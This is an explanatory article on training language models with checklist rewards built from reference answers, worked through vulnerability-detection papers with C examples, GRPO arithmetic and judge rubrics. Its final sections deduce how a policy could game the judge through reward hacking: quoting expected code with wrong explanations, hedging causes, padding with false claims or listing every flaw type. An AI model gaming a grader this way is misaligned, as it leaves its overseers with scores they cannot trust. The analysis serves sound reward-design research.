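# Checklists built from a reference answer as rewards for model reasoning

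## Why models are trained against a judge with a checklist

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, for example by verifying a sum or running tests on a function. Programs can't check a diagnosis this way, or an explanation of why a piece of code is unsafe. Since about 2025, researchers have instead used a second language model as a judge, which marks each answer against a checklist. A language model usually writes the checklist beforehand from a known correct answer. The best-documented case comes from computer security, where the model in training looks for flaws in code and the checklist covers its verdict, the code it cites and the mechanism it describes. The judge may still reward an answer that quotes the expected code but explains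 it wrongly.

### One pass of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In each pass, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, such as a physics problem. The responses differ because a language model picks each word partly by chance. A grader gives each response a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely and responses like the lower-scoring ones less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

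The usual algorithm in this line of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each response with the others in its group. The comparison yields the response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

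Suppose a grader marks four responses 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5. Using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is about 0.33 here.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.51 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.90 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.90 |

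A positive advantage makes a response more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero changes nothing (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). The advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the other responses' rewards, so if the grader had given all four responses 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) describes this happening with software flaws so easy or so hard that every response earns the same reward.

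Some methods omit the division by the standard deviation. Lambert notes that this division gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong, and *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) only subtracts the mean. Implementations also compute the standard deviation differently, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared distances would lower response A's advantage from 1.51 to 1.31.

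In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces a wrong step in a high-reward response as much as the correct steps around it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that rewards each reasoning step separately, but it needs a grader that can score steps.

### Where exact checks run out

In mathematics, a few lines of code can grade an answer by comparing the final number with the known one, and in programming, unit tests can check the code. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims to extend training beyond these to questions in medicine and science where a good answer has to satisfy several criteria at once. The older substitute was a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Reward models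 need many such comparisons, and according to Gunjal and colleagues they tend to base their scores on length, formatting and the annotators' habits.

Checking for a security flaw by running the program means reproducing the flaw, which takes particular software versions and a working environment for them. *From SFT to RL*, by Li and colleagues, gives this as the obstacle to collecting testable flaws in bulk.

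Researchers do have many labels recording whether a function contained a flaw, and computing a reward for the right label takes almost no work. But the label has only two values, so on a balanced set a random guess earns the reward half the time, and GRPO reinforces a lucky guess exactly as strongly as a sound analysis of the same code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "spurious reasoning" for a flawed route to a correct answer. Asking for the type of flaw as well makes guessing harder, though perhaps not by much, since a few types, such as the buffer overflow, are common enough that guessing one of them has a reasonable chance of being right.

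### Judges, rubrics and reference items

A judge is a language model that grades the policy's responses to provide the reward. Unlike a string comparison, it can take an explanation into account. In the simplest arrangement, the judge gives one overall grade, as in one of Gunjal and colleagues' baselines, which used a scale from 1 to 10. The judge then has to choose its own criteria, and it may give a 6 to both a right answer with a bad explanation and a wrong answer with a good one.

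A rubric puts the criteria in writing. Lambert gives an example for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts. One item requires exactly five artefacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and a softer one concerns engaging language. Chen and colleagues use a scale from educational assessment to sort grading schemes by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic scheme gives a single grade, an analytic one scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic one consists of yes-or-no items.

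Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to combine the marks for separate items into the single number GRPO needs. In the first, the judge answers yes or no on each item, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight of all items. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a checklist has one item of each kind, a response that satisfies all but the optional item earns 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. In the second, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns a single grade from 1 to 10. This avoids tuning the weights by hand, but nobody can tell from the grade which items the response lost marks on.

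Experts can write the criteria. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but few projects could afford that for training data. A cheaper method is to derive the criteria from a reference item, the known correct material for one training example. Gunjal and colleagues used a reference answer, from which OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 rubric items. The policy, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 responses to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

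A checklist is a list of grading criteria written for one example and based on its reference answer. Li and colleagues call theirs a specification. Rubric is the broader term for any written grading criteria. A reference answer may not be the only good answer. A rubric-writing prompt that Lambert reprints includes the warning that the reference answer is "not necessarily exhaustive" and should serve only as guidance.

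### From constitutions to checklists

*Constitutional AI* (2022) was an early landmark. It trained a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harms, using feedback from a language model that applied a short list of written principles. The principles were the same for every prompt. The main distinction in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) is between a constitution, which states general criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and a prompt-specific rubric, which states criteria for the case at hand. The survey also places in this lineage 2024 work by Mu and colleagues that used written rules directly as rewards in safety training.

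Researchers moved to prompt-specific criteria after verifiable rewards succeeded in mathematics and code. According to Lambert, researchers in late 2024 and 2025 wanted more of that kind of training and looked for "nearly-verifiable" criteria for prompts without checkable answers. Better judge models probably helped. In 2025, Viswanathan and colleagues extracted checklists from users' instructions. Gunjal and colleagues wrote theirs from reference answers and used the scores as rewards in GRPO, which worked better than a single grade without a rubric.

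The next papers applied judges to code security. *VULPO* (Li et al., late 2025) used a judge to grade each response on several dimensions, with the public record of the flaw as its reference. *From SFT to RL* (Li et al., 2026) tested a reward for which a model first writes a separate checklist for each piece of code. The two papers share three authors, at the University of Texas at Dallas and Microsoft, so the evidence on code security comes largely from one group.

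### A flaw in code as the reference item

Vulnerability detection means deciding whether code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The following C function, a variation on an example in MITRE's *CWE-120*, contains such a flaw.

```c
void greet(char *name) {
    char buf[24] = "";
    if (name != NULL)
        strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello %s\n", buf);
}
```

The array `buf` has room for 24 characters, one of which must be the zero byte that ends the string. The function checks that a name exists (`name != NULL`) but never checks how long it is, and `strcpy` keeps copying until the name ends. A name of 24 characters or more therefore runs past the end of `buf` into neighbouring memory. MITRE lists crashes among the usual consequences, and often the execution of an attacker's own code. The repair is a length check:

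```diff
-    if (name != NULL)
+    if (name != NULL && strlen(name) < sizeof(buf))
         strcpy(buf, name);
```

A patch diff lists the lines that a fix removes (marked with a minus) and adds (marked with a plus). The versions of the function before and after the fix form a pair that is almost identical, but only the first is labeled vulnerable. Such pairs help reveal when a policy relies on superficial cues. For example, if both versions contain `strcpy`, a policy that reacts only to its presence will call both vulnerable and be wrong about the fixed one.

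A CVE identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, as defined in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, and its record describes that vulnerability. A CWE is a category of weakness, so a specific flaw in a specific product receives a CVE, never a CWE, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. The flaw in the function above belongs to CWE-120, copying a buffer without checking the size of the input, which MITRE files under the broader CWE-119.

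That hierarchy makes the category a poor basis for grading, because an exact comparison would fail a response that answered CWE-119, which is nearly right. The category-based reward in *From SFT to RL* also accepts a direct parent or child of the listed category. *VULPO* avoids using CWE labels as the standard of correctness, partly because vulnerability databases disagree about which CWE a given CVE belongs to. Its reference item consists of the CVE description, the commit message for the fix, and the patch diff.

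Real flaws are rarely as self-contained as the one in the greeting function. In CVE-2025-21982, Li and colleagues' opening example, a function calls a helper that can return a null pointer when memory runs out, then uses the result without checking it. The calling function's code doesn't show that the helper can return null. Qwen3-4B, a small model, consistently called such code safe when the prompt contained only the calling function, but identified the missing check when the prompt also contained the helper's code.

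### Reward hacking and surface matching

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the quality its designers wanted to measure stays the same or gets worse. A policy can do this without intent, because GRPO reinforces any response that scores above its group's average. Shan and Shao treat reward hacking against a rubric as a kind of overfitting, in which the policy fits one brittle list of criteria instead of the quality the list is meant to measure.

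Surface matching is a grading error in which the judge gives a response credit for containing the expected words or code, without checking that the reasoning is correct. Both security papers raise this concern. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues want the marks for cited code to separate real localisation from "superficial pattern matching", and *From SFT to RL* uses a judge to get beyond "superficial lexical overlap". A checklist can help prevent this error or encourage it, because it specifies which mechanism the judge should look for but also contains the strings that a careless judge would search for.

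A response might report a buffer overflow in the greeting function, quote `strcpy(buf, name)`, and say the overflow happens because `name` may be a null pointer. The verdict and quotation are right, but the explanation is wrong because the line above the copy already rules out a null pointer. A programmer who relied on that explanation would leave the flaw in place.

Suppose this is response B in the group of four, which a careful judge scored 0.6. A judge that looks for surface matches gives it 1.0, the same score as the fully correct response A. The group mean rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.4. Response B's advantage rises from 0.30 to 1.00, while response A's falls from 1.51 to 1.00. One such error does little damage, but if the judge makes it throughout training, the policy gets no extra reward for getting the mechanism right.

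## How a reference item becomes a checklist and then a reward

Whether a judge catches a wrong explanation depends partly on what it can compare the explanation with. In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues give the judge a checklist for the piece of code in question. The judge grades the policy's response on the checklist's three dimensions, and a formula combines the grades into a reward. The first version of *VULPO*, from November 2025, used a judge without a checklist. Its later revision adopts the checklist and almost the same judging prompts as *From SFT to RL*.

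### A flaw in a keyboard driver

*VULPO* uses CVE-2023-1079, a flaw in the Linux kernel's driver for Asus keyboards, as its case study. The vulnerable function runs when the brightness of the keyboard's backlight changes, and it ends like this:

```c
spin_lock_irqsave(&led->lock, flags);       // take the lock
led->brightness = brightness;               // store the new value
spin_unlock_irqrestore(&led->lock, flags);  // release the lock
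schedule_work(&led->work);                  // queue the hardware update
```

The lock stops two parts of the kernel from touching the brightness value at the same time. The last line queues a task for the kernel to run a little later, and sends nothing to the keyboard itself. The record of that task sits inside the structure `led`, which the kernel frees when the keyboard disconnects. Borrello (2023) disclosed the flaw in *CVE-2023-1079* and explained that the kernel's LED controller may call the function during the removal. The queued task then runs on memory that the kernel has already freed, which makes this a use-after-free (CWE-416). The lock doesn't prevent this, because the function releases it before queuing the task.

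The reference item for this flaw has three parts. The CVE description, which the US government's National Vulnerability Database publishes in NVD's *CVE-2023-1079 Detail* (2023), names the function and the use-after-free, and gives the circumstances: a malicious USB device that poses as an Asus product and disconnects. The commit message from Borrello describes the fix as a wrapper around the scheduling call, plus some checks. The patch diff makes three changes, shortened here:

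```diff
 # new wrapper asus_schedule_work, while holding the lock
+    if (!led->removed)
+        schedule_work(&led->work);

 # the vulnerable function, asus_kbd_backlight_set
-    schedule_work(&led->work);
+    asus_schedule_work(led);

 # the queued task, asus_kbd_backlight_work
-    if (led->removed)
-        return;
```

After the fix, the kernel queues the task only if removal hasn't begun. The patch also deletes an older check inside the task. That check came too late to be much use, since reading `led->removed` after the kernel has freed `led` is already a use of freed memory.

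### Filling in the template

The checklist writer in *From SFT to RL* is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its prompt contains the function and the surrounding code, a note of whether this is the vulnerable or the fixed version, the CVE description, the commit message and the diff. For vulnerable code, the model fills three slots in a template:

- the type of flaw, which it takes from the CVE description;
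- the offending snippet, which it picks from the lines the patch removed;
- the trigger condition, such as an input longer than the buffer.

A second template covers fixed code. There the verdict slot holds the absence of the old flaw, the evidence slot holds a safeguard from the lines the patch added, and the reasoning slot holds the reason the fix works. Each flaw thus produces two training examples with a checklist each. Filling in both templates by hand for the keyboard driver gives:

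| Dimension | Checklist for the vulnerable version | Checklist for the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The analysis reports a use-after-free in `asus_kbd_backlight_set`. | The analysis finds no flaw, or its list of flaws doesn't include a use-after-free. |
| Evidence | The analysis cites `schedule_work(&led->work)` as the problem. | The analysis cites `if (!led->removed)` as a safeguard. |
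| Reasoning | The analysis explains that the driver can queue the task while the device is being removed, so the task may run after the kernel has freed `led`. | The analysis explains that the driver now checks for removal, under the lock, before it queues the task. |

Even here, the writer must choose between the two pieces of code that the patch removes. Only the call to `schedule_work` causes the bug. If the writer picked the old check instead, the checklist would require the wrong evidence.

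Other patches are harder to fit to the template. The repair to the greeting function in the previous section changes only the line with the `if` and leaves the dangerous `strcpy` in place, so a writer that followed the template literally would list `if (name != NULL)` as the offending snippet. Some patches only add a missing check and remove nothing, and the printed prompt has no rule for them. The writer presumably falls back on an unchanged line near the addition, which is sensible but leaves more to its judgment.

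### Grading the three dimensions

The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, then serves as the judge during training. For each dimension it writes a brief justification and chooses a grade. These are the criteria for vulnerable code:

| Dimension | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Names the type of flaw on the checklist, whatever else it reports | (no such grade) | Doesn't mention that type |
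| Evidence | Quotes the snippet, or a variation with the same meaning | Names the right variable or the surrounding logic, or quotes a huge block that happens to contain the snippet | Cites no specific code, or the wrong code |
| Reasoning | Explains both the root cause and the consequence | Explains the general problem but misses technical details | Gives a wrong or generic explanation |

A correct verdict is worth +1 and an incorrect one −1. The other two dimensions are worth 1, 0.5 or 0.

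For the verdict here, the response has to name the right type of flaw, not just answer "vulnerable". It doesn't have to explain the cause, which is judged only under reasoning. The reasoning criterion is a little broader than the line on the checklist. The writer's template calls for a trigger condition, while the judge's rubric requires a cause and a consequence, so a response that gives the trigger but not the resulting memory error might get only half the mark.

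For fixed code, the verdict is correct if the response finds nothing wrong or reports only flaws other than the patched one. The judge doesn't penalise reports of other flaws because the data record only that the patch removed one particular flaw, and the function may well contain others. A response earns the evidence mark by quoting the safeguard and the reasoning mark by explaining why the code is now safe. A vague acknowledgment that the code looks safe earns half the reasoning mark.

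### From grades to a reward

The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × evidence + 0.4 × reasoning

Li and colleagues add a verdict gate, meaning that evidence and reasoning count only if the verdict is correct. A wrong verdict therefore always yields −0.4. A correct one yields between 0.4 and 1.0:

| | Reasoning incorrect | Reasoning partly correct | Reasoning correct |
|---|---|---|---|
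| **Evidence incorrect** | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Evidence partly correct** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Evidence correct** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

*From SFT to RL* describes the gate in its text but leaves it out of the printed formula. As printed, the formula would give a response with the wrong verdict and full marks on everything else a reward of −0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = +0.2. The revised *VULPO* includes the gate in the formula as a factor that is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

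This gate stops the policy from earning marks for quotations when it misses the flaw, but it can also penalize a good answer. The keyboard flaw arises from a race between the LED controller and the removal of the device. A response could reasonably report it as a race condition, quote the right line and describe how the task comes to run on freed memory. If the judge decided that "race condition" doesn't match "use-after-free", the response would get −0.4, the same score as a response that called the code safe. The checklist template reduces this risk a little, because the type only has to match in meaning.

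Li and colleagues base the weights on their observation that many model responses name the right type of flaw but fail to find the relevant code, and that some responses that do find it still give the wrong root cause. This is a good reason to grade the three separately, and perhaps to give reasoning more weight than evidence. It doesn't show that 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 are better than, say, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and Li and colleagues leave the sensitivity analysis to future work. Currently, changing a wrong verdict to a right one adds at least 0.8 to the reward, more than the 0.6 difference between the worst and best responses with a correct verdict.

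### The earlier reward without a checklist

In the November version of *VULPO*, the judge read the reference item itself alongside the response. A correct diagnosis earned 0.6 and a wrong one −0.6. The response could earn at most 0.2 more for locating the flaw and another 0.2 for matching the meaning of the CVE description. Li and colleagues gave no negative marks for these two because some CVE descriptions and commit messages are incomplete or contain irrelevant material, so a low mark might be due to a problem in the reference item.

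The first component differs most from the checklist reward. In November, a response counted as correct only if its explanation of the root cause matched the reference item's. A response that reported a use-after-free in the keyboard driver but gave the wrong mechanism would have lost 0.6. Under the later formula, it passes the gate and earns at least 0.4.

That version had no stated gate either. Under its rules, a wrong diagnosis could still earn marks for location and relevance, although the paper's discussion is based on every wrong response receiving −0.6. A response did lose 0.2 if it broke the required format of a reasoning section followed by an answer. It got the lowest mark on every dimension if the reasoning and the answer contradicted each other, for instance if the code was safe according to the reasoning but vulnerable according to the answer.

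The training program then multiplied each reward by two weights. The first was greater than 1 for vulnerable code. Calling fixed code safe is easier than finding and explaining a flaw, so with equal rewards the policy could learn to call nearly everything safe. The second weight depended on how many of the eight responses in the group were correct. It was 3 if none were, 1 if half were and 0 if all were, which shifted training towards examples the policy solved only occasionally.

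### Grading two printed responses

*VULPO* prints the output of its trained Qwen3-4B model for both versions of the keyboard driver. The model's prompt contained the function and the definitions of the functions it calls, but not the code that removes the device. I made the grades below by applying the rubric by hand with the two checklists above.

| Dimension | Output for the vulnerable version | Output for the fixed version |
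|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Correct (+1) | Correct (+1) |
| Evidence | Correct (1) | Partly correct (0.5) |
| Reasoning | Correct (1) | Correct (1) |
| **Reward** | **1.0** | **0.9** |

For the vulnerable version, the output reports a use-after-free (CWE-416). It quotes `schedule_work(&led->work)` and explains that nothing keeps `led` valid once the function has released the lock, so if the device disappears before the task runs, the task will follow invalid pointers and cause crashes or corrupt data. The reasoning deserves full marks because it covers both the cause and the consequence.

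The output has two flaws that the checklist doesn't cover. It gives `platform_driver_remove` as an example of how the removal might happen, whereas the crash log in Borrello's disclosure shows the kernel's functions for disconnecting USB input devices. It also proposes cancelling the task on removal, which might not be enough because the LED controller could queue the task again after the cancellation. The real fix refuses new tasks once removal has begun. A strict grader might deduct points for the `platform_driver_remove` example, though it is only an aside in an otherwise correct account.

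For the fixed version, the output reports no flaw and gives the right reason, which is that the wrapper takes the lock again and queues the task only if `led->removed` is false. But the printed answer describes the check without quoting `if (!led->removed)`, and the rubric for fixed code, unlike the one for vulnerable code, makes no allowance for variations with the same meaning. The answer therefore gets half marks for evidence.

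That deduction depends on which part of the patch the checklist writer named as the safeguard. The patch also added the call `asus_schedule_work(led)`, which the output quotes. If the checklist had named that call instead, the same response would have earned 1.0. The paper also omits part of the output where the model introduces the wrapper, and an exact quotation in the missing passage could have earned the full mark too.

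Li and colleagues report that several much larger models got the vulnerable version wrong. Some called it safe, mainly because they treated a lock as sufficient protection, and others named the wrong type of flaw. The checklist reward gives both mistakes the same penalty, −0.4.

### What the judge is shown

The judge's prompt in *From SFT to RL* includes the checklist, the response, and whether the code is vulnerable or fixed. It doesn't include the source code, the CVE description, the commit message or the diff.

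| Model | Source code | Reference item | Checklist | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | No | No | Writes it |
| Checklist writer | Yes | Yes | Writes it | No |
| Judge, checklist reward | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge, root-cause reward | Only the lines in the diff | Yes | No | Yes |

The judge can therefore compare an explanation with the expected one, but it can't check the explanation against the code. A careful judge would catch the explanation that blames the greeting function's overflow on a null pointer, because the checklist would give a missing length check as the cause. But if a response correctly described the missing length check and then made a false claim about another line, the judge couldn't look that line up. The mistaken aside about `platform_driver_remove` is a mild real example.

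The judge can't detect a bad checklist either. If the writer had chosen the old `if (led->removed)` check as the offending snippet, every response that correctly quoted `schedule_work(&led->work)` would lose the 0.2 for evidence whenever that example came up in training.

The paper is less clear about how much of the response the judge receives. The prompt for the root-cause reward, described below, defines the analysis as the full text, including the model's reasoning and its final answer. The checklist prompt has a slot labelled "analysis" but does not define it. Li and colleagues also say they modified the prompts slightly for presentation, so the code in OpenVul, their public release, is a better source for the exact wording.

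### Three simpler rewards

*From SFT to RL* compares the checklist with three other rewards, each of which pays +1 for success and −1 for failure.

The first uses only the binary label. The policy is prompted to end its response with a marker for "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", and a program compares that marker with the dataset label.

The second compares the category and accepts closely related ones. For the keyboard flaw, a response may name CWE-416 or its direct parent, CWE-825, but a more distant ancestor such as CWE-119 is too general to count.

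The third, the root-cause match, uses a judge that reads the reference item and decides whether the response explains the actual cause of the known flaw. A response that calls the code vulnerable for the wrong reason is graded "partially incorrect", which counts as a failure in training.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the vulnerable keyboard function. The first is the output graded above. The second also reports a use-after-free, but says that `led` was invalid before the function began and cites the wrong line. The third reports an unchecked brightness value, and the fourth calls the code safe because of the lock. The table shows each response's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

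| Response | Binary label | CWE match | Root-cause match | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flaw, right cause | +1 (+0.58) | +1 (+1.00) | +1 (+1.73) | 1.0 (+1.44) |
| Right type, wrong cause | +1 (+0.58) | +1 (+1.00) | −1 (−0.58) | 0.4 (+0.42) |
| Wrong type | +1 (+0.58) | −1 (−1.00) | −1 (−0.58) | −0.4 (−0.93) |
| "Safe" | −1 (−1.73) | −1 (−1.00) | −1 (−0.58) | −0.4 (−0.93) |

The binary label reinforces three of the responses equally, although two of them are wrong about the flaw. The root-cause match reinforces only the correct one. The checklist falls in between, and in this group it makes the second response more likely even though that response's explanation is wrong.

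The checklist has an advantage when no response is fully correct, which must be common early in training on hard examples. If the policy had written only the last three responses, the root-cause match would have given each of them −1, so the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The checklist would still have favoured the one that named the right type of flaw. That gives the policy a signal to learn from, though whether it leads to progress or a bad habit depends on what the policy goes on to learn. This fits one of the reasons Li and colleagues give for the checklist, which is that a reward based only on the outcome can't separate responses of different quality that reach the same conclusion.

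In practice, the simpler measures often reward different responses. Li and colleagues checked 400 responses from the untrained Qwen3-4B and found 138 that correctly labelled vulnerable code as vulnerable. Only 16 of those named an acceptable category, and 9 of the 16 (56.3%) described a root cause unrelated to the real one. Of the other 122, which named the wrong category, about 8 (6.6%) identified the correct root cause. A category match would therefore have rewarded 16 responses and a root-cause match about 15, but only 7 responses would have been rewarded under both.

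On fixed code, the root-cause match is in one respect more lenient than the checklist. Its judge marks a response wrong only if the response claims that the old flaw, with exactly the same root cause, is still present. For example, if a response reports an out-of-bounds access in a different place from the original, the prompt tells the judge to let it pass as an unknown flaw. The checklist template excludes any flaw of the old type. A response that reported a different use-after-free in the fixed keyboard driver would break the checklist's rule as written, though the judge applying the checklist might still accept it because its instructions refer to the specific flaw.

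### The cost of one checklist per example

The training set in *From SFT to RL* has 15,594 examples, and each needs its own checklist before training with this reward can begin. The code and its context average about 2,000 tokens per example, so the checklist writer has to read roughly 31 million tokens, plus the reference items. People also have to design the templates and the rubric, and another field would need new ones, since a slot for deleted lines of code, for example, wouldn't apply to a medical answer.

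Generating the checklists seems to take less inference compute than judging the responses, although Li and colleagues call the amount significant. With eight responses per example, as in *VULPO*, each pass through the data takes eight judge calls per example, whether the reward uses a checklist or a root-cause match. Generating the checklist adds one call per example, and later passes can reuse it. The judge's prompt probably also gets shorter, because three lines of checklist replace the description, the commit message and the diff.

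Li and colleagues kept the root-cause match as the default in *From SFT to RL*, even though the checklist made training more efficient. They cite the extra work of designing and generating the checklists, and the settings they had not yet tested.

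## What the scoring rules allow a response to get away with

A policy can earn most of the checklist reward without explaining a flaw correctly. The scores and advantages below are deduced from the rules and prompts that Li and colleagues published, not measured in training. Unless otherwise noted, they hold for a judge that applies the rubric carefully.

### The price of a quotation

The response to the greeting function that reports a buffer overflow, quotes `strcpy(buf, name)` and blames a null pointer earns 0.4 for the verdict, 0.2 for the evidence and nothing for the reasoning, or 0.6 in total. The root-cause reward for the same response is −1. The table adds a third grader, a judge that gives full marks for reasoning whenever it finds the expected code or terms.

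| Response to the greeting function | Checklist, careful judge | Checklist, surface matching | Root-cause match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow, exact line, missing length check explained | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1 |
| Overflow, exact line, "unsafe copy" | 0.8 | 1.0 | Depends on the judge |
| Overflow, no code cited, missing length check explained | 0.8 | 0.8 | +1 |
| Overflow, exact line, null pointer blamed | 0.6 | 1.0 | −1 |
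| Overflow and nothing else | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 |
| "Safe" | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1 |

The wrong explanation therefore gets 0.6 from the formula even when the judge makes no mistake, and the remaining 0.4 from surface matching.

The second row is perhaps more worrying, because "unsafe copy" is the rubric's own example of partly correct reasoning. A response that quotes the line and calls it an unsafe copy earns 0.8, the same as one that explains the flaw in full but cites no code, because a quotation is worth half the reasoning grade. An exact tie should be rare in practice. A full explanation will almost always mention `name` or `buf`, and naming the right variable earns half the evidence mark, which would raise the score to 0.9.

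A text search could produce the 0.8 answer. Flawfinder, an older security tool, does roughly this by scanning code for dangerous functions such as `strcpy`. When Li and colleagues ran it on 984 vulnerable functions for *VULPO*, it flagged 204 but identified the root cause in only 16. They didn't grade its warnings with a checklist, so the results don't show how many of the other 188 would have passed the verdict gate.

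### One passing response in a group of eight

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, and on hard examples this conversion can erase the difference between a good explanation and a bad one. Suppose seven of eight responses fail the gate and score −0.4, while the eighth scores *d* higher. The group mean is then *d*/8 above −0.4, so the eighth response is 7*d*/8 above the mean and each of the others is *d*/8 below it.

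variance = [(7*d*/8)² + 7 × (*d*/8)²] / 8 = 7*d*²/64

standard deviation = √7 × *d*/8

advantage = (7*d*/8) / (√7 × *d*/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

The amount *d* cancels, so the one response that scored differently gets an advantage of 2.65 whether it scored 1.0 for a complete answer or 0.6 for the null-pointer story. An implementation that divides by seven when it averages the squared distances would give 2.47 in both cases. Such groups are probably common, because Li and colleagues found that their training examples skew heavily towards hard ones.

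*VULPO* subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the difference survives:

| Score of the lone exception | *d* | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.65 | 1.225 |

The training program then multiplies both figures by the weights for label and difficulty. These weights should be the same in both cases if "correct" in the difficulty weight means passing the gate, so the complete answer keeps its 40% lead. Li and colleagues dropped the division for another reason: it may over-amplify easy examples and suppress hard ones.

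Without the division, the wrong explanation still gets a positive advantage, though a smaller one. Its advantage turns negative when the group mean rises above 0.6. If the other seven responses all score either 1.0 or −0.4, five complete answers bring the mean to exactly 0.6, so training discourages the wrong explanation only when at least six are complete. With the root-cause reward, one correct response in the group is enough to discourage it.

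### False claims and long lists

A false claim next to a correct explanation doesn't lower the score, because the judge has no access to the code and the rubric has no deduction for false statements. Suppose a response explains the missing length check perfectly, then adds that an attacker can also control the format string in `printf`. The added claim is false, because the greeting function's format string is fixed, but the response still gets 1.0.

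A response can also hedge by giving a wrong cause alongside the expected one, for example that the overflow happens because `name` may be null or too long. The prompt doesn't cover this case, so a judge could reasonably give full marks.

When the code is vulnerable, the judge also ignores any extra flaws the response reports, which gives the policy an incentive to list every common type of flaw in case one is right.

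The fixed version in each pair is the main deterrent to listing vulnerability types without understanding the code. The two versions look almost alike, so a policy that does this will usually give the same list for both. Let *p* be the share of pairs for which the list contains the right type, and let *v* be the reward for such a list on the vulnerable version. On the fixed version, the response loses 0.4 if it names the old type and gains 0.4 if it omits it. Either way, it gets no marks for reasoning because it calls the code unsafe.

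average on vulnerable code = *pv* − 0.4(1 − *p*)

average on fixed code = 0.4(1 − *p*) − 0.4*p*

average over the pair = *p*(*v* − 0.4)/2

A bare list has *v* = 0.4, so it averages zero however many types it contains. If the response attaches a suspicious line and a vague description to each type, *v* can reach 0.8 and the average can reach 0.2*p*. Always replying that the code looks safe scores −0.4 on vulnerable code and 0.6 on fixed code, an average of 0.1. The annotated list does better than that if it contains the right type more than half the time (*p* > 0.5). Both averages are far below the 1.0 for complete answers on both versions.

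This calculation assumes that the judge penalises listing the old type on fixed code, but its instructions don't specify whether it should. A lenient judge might not penalise a vague "possible buffer overflow". If it never did, an annotated list of every type would earn 0.8 on vulnerable code and 0.4 on fixed code, an average of 0.6.

*VULPO*'s weights also weaken the deterrent. The difficulty weight is above 1 when few responses are correct and below 1 when most are. It therefore increases the lister's gain when the lister is the only one of eight responses to pass on vulnerable code, and shrinks its penalty when it is the only one to fail on the fixed version. The extra weight on vulnerable code widens this gap. Li and colleagues found that making that extra weight too large worsened performance, and they suspect that it biased the policy towards a few high-reward patterns.

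### Fixes that only add lines

When a patch only adds lines, the checklist writer has no removed line to name as the offending snippet. *From SFT to RL* itself uses one such flaw as a case study, CVE-2024-46769, in the Linux driver for an Intel controller. The driver calls `devm_kasprintf` to build a chip's name. That function returns a null pointer if memory runs out, and the driver didn't check for one. Han (2024), in *spi*, fixed this by inserting three lines, one of them blank. Here is the patch, with the call's arguments left out and comments added:

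```diff
     pdata->name = devm_kasprintf(...);  // build the chip's name
+    if (!pdata->name)
+        return -ENOMEM;                 // stop if memory ran out
+
     pdata->nr_parts = 1;
```

For the fixed version, the template works well, because the safeguard is the added check. For the vulnerable version, the writer has to depart from its instructions. The sensible choice is the unchanged call to `devm_kasprintf`, which the diff happens to show as context. But a model trying to follow the template could also choose something else. The table gives the likely reward for a response that quotes the call and explains the flaw correctly:

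| Snippet on the checklist | Evidence grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The call to `devm_kasprintf` | Correct | 1.0 |
| The added check, `if (!pdata->name)` | Partly correct, for naming the right variable | 0.9 |
| The next line, `pdata->nr_parts = 1` | Probably incorrect | 0.8 |

The loss is never more than 0.2. The added check in the middle row doesn't exist in the vulnerable code, so a response can quote it exactly only by proposing the repair. That response would get full marks for evidence without citing any of the code it was supposed to analyse.

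Even the sensible choice, quoting the call to `devm_kasprintf`, is weaker evidence than quoting a removed line would be. The call appears in both versions, so quoting it doesn't show that the policy detected the missing check.

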